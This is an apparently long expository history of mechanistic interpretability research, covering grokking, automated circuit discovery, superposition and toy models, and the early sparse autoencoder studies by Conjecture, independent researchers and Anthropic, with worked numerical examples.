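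Because the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could trace how it formed during training. They measured how well saved copies of the network did on the training sums with the five frequencies removed from the output. Removing them should do little harm if a copy was still relying on memorised answers. They also measured how well each copy did with only those frequencies kept.

The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the circle algorithm, but its accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network shed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, because the circle algorithm solves the task with smaller ones. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, their networks never grokked.

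So the sudden change in behaviour followed a slow change inside the model. If this were also true of larger models, researchers might be able to see a dangerous ability coming. But Nanda and colleagues said they could not predict when the sudden change would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive measures of this kind of internal change from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the model.

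The paper led to a small line of research. In February 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the approach to group operations, a broader class of mathematical tasks, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) to test the claim from *Zoom In* that different networks learn the same circuits. Later that year Zhong and colleagues complicated this claim. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), they showed that transformers can learn modular addition by either of two algorithms, which they called "Clock" and "Pizza". Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, and used the theory to predict new effects, including that networks can lose the general solution after learning it.

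Nanda and colleagues wrote that their work "draws heavily" on Anthropic's techniques and framework. Nanda also thanked Anthropic's interpretability team, and Chris Olah in particular, for mentorship, saying the investigation "would never have happened" without it. Of the outside studies, this one relied most on a lab. But Anthropic had not explained how a network's neurons and attention heads together carry out a complete task.

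### Automating the search

Both studies took a great deal of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described a routine common to earlier circuit research. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide which parts of the network to consider, and run patching experiments until they have removed every connection that doesn't matter. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

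ACDC starts by representing the whole network as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever one feeds into another. As in Anthropic's framework, a head can have an edge to any component in a later layer. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail used in the ACDC paper.

ACDC works from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the predictions now depart from the original model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. With a threshold of 0.01, it would remove an edge if the divergence rose from 0.050 to 0.053, but keep it if the divergence rose to 0.2.

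One test used a circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand. In the task they studied, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the three researchers had already identified, and these covered all five component types in their circuit.

However, ACDC tended to miss heads that work against the correct answer, such as the negative heads in the indirect-object circuit, because removing them doesn't hurt performance. Its results also depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and metric. The hand-made circuits were an uncertain standard for judging its output, since the researchers who built them had reported gaps in their own understanding. Researchers still had to work out what each remaining component did.

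### Code, problem lists and careers

All three studies appeared within about 13 months of Anthropic's induction-heads paper, cited it, and used its vocabulary. That is the timing one would expect if a lab was setting the agenda. However, the outside researchers themselves chose the tasks and the emphasis on complete circuits for narrow behaviours.

After leaving Anthropic, Nanda wrote a public substitute for the lab's unreleased Garcon tool, and through it Garcon shaped how outside researchers worked. He first called the library EasyTransformer and later *TransformerLens*. In its documentation he says he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" when he tried to do independent research, and that Garcon's interface heavily inspired the library's core features. It lets users load an open model, record any of its activations, and change them while the model runs. Redwood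 published the code for the indirect-object study in a version of EasyTransformer.

Nanda also told newcomers what to work on. At the end of 2022 he began a series of forum posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and rated each problem by difficulty. The easiest were meant to take a beginner between a few days and two weeks. Many of the problems continued Anthropic's work on small language models and superposition, while others came from outside studies, such as whether there are more kinds of backup head. A reader turned the list into a *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* so people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Nanda called *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a talk he gave to an effective altruism audience, "in part an ad" for the series. By July 2024 he no longer recommended the list,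 noting that it left out sparse autoencoders, a method that labs and outsiders had since taken up.

Training programmes such as MATS and ARENA gave newcomers mentors and colleagues. ARENA, a course for people who want to work on AI safety, built interpretability exercises on TransformerLens. Outsiders depended on the labs much more for ideas than for money. Redwood's REMIX programme supported the ACDC study, and the computing power came from FAR AI, Conjecture and Hofvarpnir Studios, none of them a frontier lab. Saphra and Wiegreffe name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute among the sources of grants for mechanistic work.

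Several of these outside researchers later went to work for AI labs. Nanda joined Google DeepMind and was running its mechanistic interpretability team by July 2025. Arthur Conmy was at Redwood when the indirect-object paper came out in November 2022, and listed himself as independent on the ACDC paper in April 2023. He was also at Google DeepMind by September 2025, when Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Michael Hanna, who led the study of number comparison, became an Anthropic Fellow and helped build the circuit-finding library announced in Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing*.

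Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 most of the new work appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated on Discord, on Slack and at invitation-only workshops, rather than in journals or at conferences. Some people in the alignment community, who work on keeping advanced AI under human control, argued against publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. The indirect-object and grokking papers did appear at an academic conference. Still, when Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for mechanistic interpretability together with machine learning, they found only 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 in a similar search for interpretable machine learning.

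### The complaint from computational linguistics

NLP researchers objected that the newcomers kept rediscovering known ideas. Activation patching, the technique behind both path patching and ACDC, is a good example. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda described running a model on a question about which sport Babe Ruth played, but making one part of it compute as though the question were about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes to basketball, that part contains the relevant knowledge.

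Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from that year by Meng and colleagues on editing facts in language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. The guide classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper by Meng and colleagues.

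In 2023 several NLP researchers complained in public. Yonatan Belinkov said that one widely noticed paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier work, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

The charge is fair about the introductory guides, which shaped what newcomers read, but it fits the circuit studies less well. Wang and colleagues presented path patching as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' method. Conmy and colleagues cited both 2020 groups' work on causal methods, and compared ACDC with two algorithms they adapted from earlier research on language models.

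Saphra and Wiegreffe also object that "mechanistic" had come to identify a social group. Strictly, the word requires a causal explanation in terms of a network's internal states. The 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's state to correct its verbs arguably meets that standard, while a later paper that only describes activations does not. In practice, people often used the word for whatever the new community produced. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves sorted papers for their history by the lead authors' connections and backgrounds.

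They also credit the newcomers with interpretability's new popularity, and say that nobody could deny the community's energy and resources. Students wanted to work on the subject and funders wanted to pay for it, so many NLP researchers adopted the label themselves. The newcomers also raised new questions, such as how attention heads work together, and interest grew in how circuits form during training, which NLP researchers had already begun to study.

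Mechanistic and NLP researchers started talking to each other. The BlackboxNLP workshop invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that his community had tried to publish at academic conferences but not at the NLP venues where people pursued similar goals.

### Doubts within AI safety

Some people who shared the newcomers' worries about advanced AI doubted that circuit analysis would help. Räuker, Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had argued in a 2022 survey that one way to evaluate interpretability research is to use its findings for something practical. Wang and colleagues followed this suggestion. Their circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they repeated the other name too, by inserting "Mary had a good day" between the words about the trip to the store and those about John giving away a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher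 probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

The experiment supports Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit, but it's weak evidence that understanding the circuit is useful. They admitted that someone could have found the same trick without knowing anything about the circuit.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, continued the argument in 2023 in a series of forum posts, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers solve real problems. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in an essay from the same year, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that using interpretability to catch a deceptive AI was out of reach.

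The circuit studies gave these critics little reason to change their minds, because each explained one narrow behaviour in models far smaller than the ones people worried about. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe thought the alignment community might eventually turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that if it did, many of the researchers might leave and some of the funding could disappear.

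## Superposition as the central problem, 2022

Polysemantic neurons blocked circuit analysis in the MLP layers. Anthropic's path expansion works only for attention, so researchers had to interpret individual MLP neurons, and few of those in language models had a single clear meaning.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If tracking 5,000 properties of the text would improve the model's predictions, training might give those properties directions that overlap slightly, and each neuron would then take part in many features. Researchers could respond by training models with less superposition, which Anthropic tried first, or by finding the overlapping directions after training.

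### The softmax linear unit

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, June 2022) changed the function that neurons apply to their inputs. Many transformers use one called GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax gives each neuron a share between zero and one, with the shares adding up to one and the largest inputs getting most of the total. Each input is then multiplied by its neuron's share, so inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) stay roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter in each place. A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength, while a feature with its own neuron keeps it, which should push features towards single neurons during training.

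SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With this change, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

Members of the team then judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without, without knowing which kind each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading text snippets that made it fire strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer models, the figure rose only from 33% to 42%, and the team didn't know why. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored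 about halfway between the two kinds, so SoLU alone doesn't explain the whole increase.

The team could now interpret neurons in layers where it had previously made almost no progress. Three neurons in early layers fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer fired on numbers only when they referred to a count of people. A neuron in a late layer fired on the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers".

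But the LayerNorm that restored performance also enlarged the activations SoLU had shrunk, so features spread across neurons could persist as small activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it. He did this informally and not blind, but Elhage and colleagues took the result seriously. They warned that someone who looked only at the clean neurons could wrongly believe they had seen every feature.

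They later lost confidence in the 60% figure as well, because a neuron that seems to respond to one thing when it fires strongly may respond to others when it fires weakly. The change in performance may have been the more lasting result. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged features from sharing neurons and recovered when LayerNorm allowed sharing again. The team called this the first real, if circumstantial, evidence for superposition. However, they had added LayerNorm to make training work better, which could explain part of the recovery.

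### A network with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so nobody can check directly whether it stores them in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022) got round this by inventing the features. Each input is a list of n numbers, x_1 to x_n, and each number is the strength of one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m, which is smaller, and then rebuild them:

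h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the m-dimensional space, and b is a list of learned constants, the biases. Written out for one feature, the output is

x′_i = ReLU(Σ_j (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

The dot product W_i·W_j is therefore the amount by which feature j leaks into the output for feature i. The paper calls this leakage interference. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by how important each feature is:

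L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks, in which the loss behaves roughly like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, but the second rises with every overlap between features, positive or negative, and in a linear network this rise always cancels the fall. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is active, because it pushes the other outputs below zero and the ReLU sets them to zero. When features are very sparse, nearly all inputs have one active feature or none.

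### Five features in two dimensions

With m = 2, the feature directions can be drawn as arrows on a page. When all five features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. For arrows of length one, the overlap is cos 72° = 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 otherwise. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the five sums are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative ones. A bias of −0.31 removes the leakage into the two neighbours, but it also cuts feature 1 to 0.69. Longer arrows make up for that. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of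 −0.45, the network rebuilds the input exactly, but it goes wrong when two features are active:

| Active at strength 1 | Sums before the bias, features 1 to 5 | Outputs, features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17, 0.45 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.89, 1.89, −0.72, −2.34, −0.72 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.28, 0.89, 0.28, −0.72, −0.72 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

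When two neighbouring features are active together, they reinforce each other, so both come out 45% too strong. The error is much worse when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points along feature 2, so the network outputs feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3.

These weights are a hand-made illustration for features at full strength. A feature at strength 0.5 would come out at only 0.28, which is a reason to prefer a milder bias. The trained networks did learn a slightly negative bias, with somewhat longer arrows.

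Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active in 20% of inputs, and two or more are active in about 2%. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in 81% of inputs, and the network does better to store only two features properly.

### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

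The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features in one dimension. The network can store only the more important feature, or store both in opposite directions, W = (1, −1). Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, let the features have importance 1 and I, with I < 1, and leave out the biases. Storing only the first feature gives an average loss of Ip/3. Storing both gives an average loss of (1 + I)p²/6, because errors arise only when both are active. Storing both is therefore better when p is below 2I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it is worth storing only if features are active less than about 18% of the time.

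Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found regions where the extra feature was absent, was in superposition, or had the dimension to itself. They described the jumps between regions as a phase change. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this smallest case exactly and found that some borders are less sharp, because the best weights can shift smoothly as sparsity changes. He also found a region the team had missed, where both features are common and important and the network may represent them in the same direction, making them indistinguishable.

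With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the networks formed surprisingly tidy shapes. The paper measures what fraction of a dimension a feature gets by

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1), or a half, and a feature in a pentagon gets two fifths. The trained networks clustered at these values and a few others, such as two thirds for triangles and three quarters for tetrahedra. The arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel each other would spread out on a sphere.

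Less uniform features distorted the shapes. When the team made one feature in a pentagon about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" of anything beyond the toy model.

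A separate experiment tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition. The network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. One absolute value normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were common, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons served several, until all were highly polysemantic. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one main feature and some weaker ones. Judged by their strongest activations, these neurons would have appeared to respond to a single feature, and the same weakness undermined the SoLU measurements.

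The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its dimension, but interference between features active at the same time limits the layer to far fewer features. Elhage and colleagues adapted a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They showed that accurate recovery needs the number of dimensions m to be at least proportional to n(1 − S) log(1/(1 − S)), where n is the number of features and S is the probability that a feature is inactive. If the unknown constant is set to 1, that allows about 22 features per dimension when each is active once in 100 inputs, and about 145 when each is active once in 1,000.

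### Three ways forward

The team's interest in superposition came from safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it contains no circuit for some kind of deception. In a model without superposition, the list of neurons would be the list of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* named three ways to get such a list:

- Train models without superposition. In the toy model, a penalty on the size of the hidden activations is enough, though the loss rises. The cost might be lower in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input.
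- Train models as usual and decode them afterwards, by searching for a larger set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. This is an old problem known as sparse coding or dictionary learning. It doesn't harm the model, but nobody knows how many directions to look for, and a large model might need a thousand times as many as it has neurons.
- Combine the two, by training a model with less superposition so that decoding becomes easier.

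Outside researchers quickly started working on this list. Anthropic had discussed preliminary results with several of them and invited comments. Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, McGrath at DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI all reproduced core results from an early draft, without Anthropic's code. Wu and Mossing called this "surprisingly easy". The experiments needed only tiny networks and made-up data, so independent researchers could contribute as easily as labs could.

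Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, worked on the first approach with Nicholas Schiefer, who also co-wrote the Anthropic paper, and Evan Hubinger. They found ways to train toy models whose neurons were monosemantic, in some cases apparently without hurting performance. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the start-up Conjecture chose decoding. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active units, on data made from known features, and recovered those features almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. In their comment on the Anthropic paper, they said its results and strategic picture had inspired their work.

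The decoding approach prevailed. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that Anthropic had itself used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Jermyn was by then one of the Anthropic authors.

Outside researchers took both the problem and the candidate solutions from "Toy Models of Superposition" and said so, which is stronger evidence that a lab set the agenda than anything in the circuit studies. The underlying ideas were older, though. Arora and colleagues had already proposed that the vector for an ambiguous word is a superposition of vectors for its meanings, and neuroscientists had been using sparse coding since the 1990s. Elhage and colleagues credit both. Their contribution was to show that training could produce superposition and to argue that interpretability depended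 on undoing it.

### What the toy model takes for granted

The toy model shows that a network will learn superposition if its input consists of sparse features and it has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. The researchers built those features into the data, so the experiment can't show that text or images consist of such features, or that a large model represents them in superposition.

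The evidence from real models was indirect. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where one would expect features to be more specific and therefore rarer. But polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. In a layer of two neurons, two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features. This isn't superposition, because there are no more features than dimensions. In 2026 the company Goodfire claimed that researchers had misread the original evidence.

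Later studies varied the toy model's assumptions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) made some of its 1,000 features more frequent than others and found that networks represented the frequent ones better. Changing the weight decay also changed the amount of superposition, which therefore depends on training as well as on the data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gave all features equal importance and described an intermediate regime where the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still fails to represent some.

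Elhage and colleagues also examined a possible link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. Interference lets an attacker disturb an important feature by slightly changing many others. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much this matters in practice, since adversarial examples have other good explanations. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) returned to the link and used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition.

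The assumption that features can be counted is harder to test, partly because "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* provisionally defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and calls this definition slightly circular. The definition also fits some known cases badly. For example, InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in one layer for a continuous range of orientations, and it isn't obvious whether they count as ten features or one.

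The network that learned addition modulo 113 raises a similar problem. It stored a sine and a cosine for each number, each with its own direction. Neither means much without the other, so it may be more natural to call the circle they describe a single two-dimensional feature. A method that looks for separate directions could find both without revealing that they form a circle.

Linearity, the assumption that features are directions whose strengths add up, passed one real test, though only in one small model of one game. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the toy-model paper, and colleagues had studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes with a hidden layer could recover the position of the pieces from its activations, but linear probes could not. Chris Olah suggested that the model might still be linear in a different set of features. Neel Nanda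 independently had the same idea and found those features. The model records whether a square holds the current player's colour or the opponent's, instead of black or white. Linear probes for these features worked, and when Nanda used their directions to change the stored board, the model played moves that were legal in the altered position. He later wrote in a comment on the paper that there had been a genuine risk that the hypothesis would prove wrong.

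Networks could in principle pack information more tightly by non-linear means. Elhage and colleagues give an example that stores two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, in a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, t is (3 + 0.62)/10 = 0.362. Its first decimal place holds a rough version of x, and the remaining digits hold y. A network can't round exactly, but it can approximate the jumps with steep slopes, and for numbers that are rarely zero this method beats any linear scheme the team compared it with. They doubted that large models do much of this, because it would be hard to learn, would use many neurons, and would require unpacking the numbers before most computations. They admitted that part of this argument was intuition. If a model did do complex computations on numbers packed this way, finding the right directions would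 not be enough to understand it.

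## Sparse autoencoders from independents and from Anthropic, 2022–2023

Decoding a trained model means finding a long list of directions, called a dictionary, so that any activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few of them. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a forum post from June 2023, gives the example of a hypothetical model that writes "prince" because its activations are 2 times a "royal" direction, plus 0.5 times a "male" direction, plus 3 times a "young" direction. Researchers see only the sums and have to work out the directions from millions of examples.

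Others had already used this technique on language. Arora and colleagues published their study of ambiguous words in 2018, and Bricken and colleagues mention work by Subramanian and colleagues that used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier language systems gave to each word. In March 2021, eighteen months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun learned a single dictionary for the residual stream across all layers of a 12-layer transformer. The independents and Anthropic both cited earlier work. They wanted to know whether the technique could undo superposition in a language model.

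### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x with n numbers in it, passes it through m units, usually more than n, of which only a few should be active at a time, and rebuilds x from those few. Both of the main papers from 2023 call these units features. "Latents" is a safer name, because a unit may or may not match something the model uses. Anthropic's version looks like this:

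f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder, on the first line, subtracts a constant vector b_d, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per latent, adds a bias for each latent, and sets negative values to zero. This gives f, the list of latent activations. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its direction, a column of W_d, then sums the results and adds b_d back. The columns of W_d are the dictionary, and m is the dictionary size.

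Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large set of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k f_k

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations, and λ sets its weight. Researchers would prefer to penalise L0, the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Each column of W_d must have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could double every direction and halve every activation, which would halve the penalty without making the activations sparser.

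Suppose two neurons have activations of 3.4 and 3.7, and the dictionary has three directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With the biases left out, A and B can rebuild the activations exactly, at strengths of 3.4 and 3.7, which add up to 7.1. A at 0.625 and C at 4.625 also rebuild them exactly, but add up to only 5.25. Even a tiny penalty therefore favours A and C. This is what happens as the penalty grows, with B at zero throughout:

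| λ | A | C | Squared error | Sum of activations | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.63 | 4.63 | 0 | 5.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 4.31 | 0.31 | 4.63 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25.25 | 0 | 0 |

These are the best possible values for fixed directions. A real encoder has to approximate them in a single pass for every input, while training is still changing the directions.

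The penalty also shrinks strengths below the values that best rebuild the input. At λ = 2, only C is active. A strength of 5 would rebuild the input best, with an error of 0.25, but the penalty lowers it to 4, which raises the error to 1.25. Researchers later tried to avoid this shrinkage with other designs, such as TopK, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders.

A latent that is inactive on every input is dead, and it tends to stay dead because a ReLU at zero passes back no gradient to change its weights. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At four points during training, they found latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps and reset their weights to point toward inputs the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

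### Conjecture's interim report

In December 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published their Conjecture experiments as *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they labelled an interim research report. They made the artificial activations from twice as many directions as dimensions, with some directions more common than others and some tending to occur together. They matched each true direction to the most similar direction in the trained dictionary and averaged the similarities.

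They hadn't been sure it would work, since an autoencoder might reconstruct its input well using quite different directions. It worked over a range of penalties almost a factor of ten wide, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. Outside this range, the autoencoder could still have a low reconstruction error while missing the true directions, so the error alone couldn't show whether it had succeeded.

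Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the team looked for signs of success that don't depend on knowing them. In the artificial data, dead latents appeared once the dictionary had more latents than there were true features, and two dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one was the right size. Neither sign was clear in a six-layer language model with a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, which might have meant that the model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving that number, because readers took it more seriously than he had intended. He suspected that he and his colleagues hadn't trained the autoencoders for long enough.

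The report was deliberately quick and unpolished, and Conjecture's code was proprietary. In June 2023 *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the experiment on artificial data and released the code. According to the post, Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the result.

### The independents' paper

Several people who worked on these replications then wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), which came out in September. One of its five authors, Sharkey, was by then at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Others listed EleutherAI (a non-profit that releases open models), the MATS programme or the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and Robert Huben listed no affiliation. Anthropic's paper followed on 4 October.

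| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 6 and 24 layers | A one-layer transformer trained for the study |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 dimensions | 512 MLP neurons |
| Dictionary size | Half to eight times the number of dimensions | 512 to 131,072 latents |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
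| Who rated interpretability | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | One human rater and Claude |
| Main comparisons | Single coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA | Neurons, and a model with shuffled weights |

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are standard ways of breaking data into directions, but they find at most one direction per dimension.

Cunningham and colleagues scored latents with a method that OpenAI had published in May 2023. GPT-4 read five pieces of text on which a latent fired strongly and wrote a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then used only the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token of ten more pieces, five on which it fired strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

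On average, latents scored far higher than any alternative in the early layers. By layer 4, counting from zero, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer latents had hardly any advantage. Many individual scores were low. The first five latents in one dictionary got 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 wasn't shown how latents affect the output, and the group suggested that this effect might make latents in late layers easier to explain.

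A second experiment used the indirect-object task again. If "Vanessa" replaces "Bob" in a sentence about Alice and Bob, the model should predict a different name. The team ran Pythia-410M on the original sentence and edited the residual stream at layer 11 until the predictions resembled those for the sentence with "Vanessa". They used the ACDC algorithm to choose which latents to change. Editing latents required fewer and smaller changes than editing PCA directions to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the penalty seems to have mattered.

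The group also looked at a few latents by hand. One fired on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. Other latents fired on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

The reconstructions lost a lot of information, though. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, roughly as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The method also worked poorly on MLP layers, where an autoencoder with twice as many latents as neurons sometimes had fewer than half its latents active often enough to score.

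### Anthropic's one-layer model

Anthropic focused on those neurons. It had also worked on an alternative, training models without superposition, but gave this up after finding that a neuron can be polysemantic even when superposition is impossible.

Bricken and colleagues explain the reason with a small example. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. So training favours the neuron with two meanings. An autoencoder minimises squared error instead, which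 the team thought would avoid this problem.

Anthropic's researchers chose the sparse autoencoder over more powerful dictionary-learning methods partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features from the activations that the model itself could not access. The autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer, so the model can probably access any feature the encoder recovers.

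Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents from a dictionary of 4,096, along with neurons, without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which corrects a weakness of the SoLU study. The median score out of 14 was 12 for latents and zero for neurons. A zero meant he couldn't even guess what the neuron represented. The difference is very large, but it comes from a single rater who worked on the project.

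Claude, used much as Cunningham and colleagues had used GPT-4, was also better at predicting latents than neurons. However, when the team shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model, Claude's median score was higher than for the real model. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on only one particular token, which made them trivial to describe. Jermyn's ratings, by contrast, favoured the real model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers, so a good automated score is weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the model has learned.

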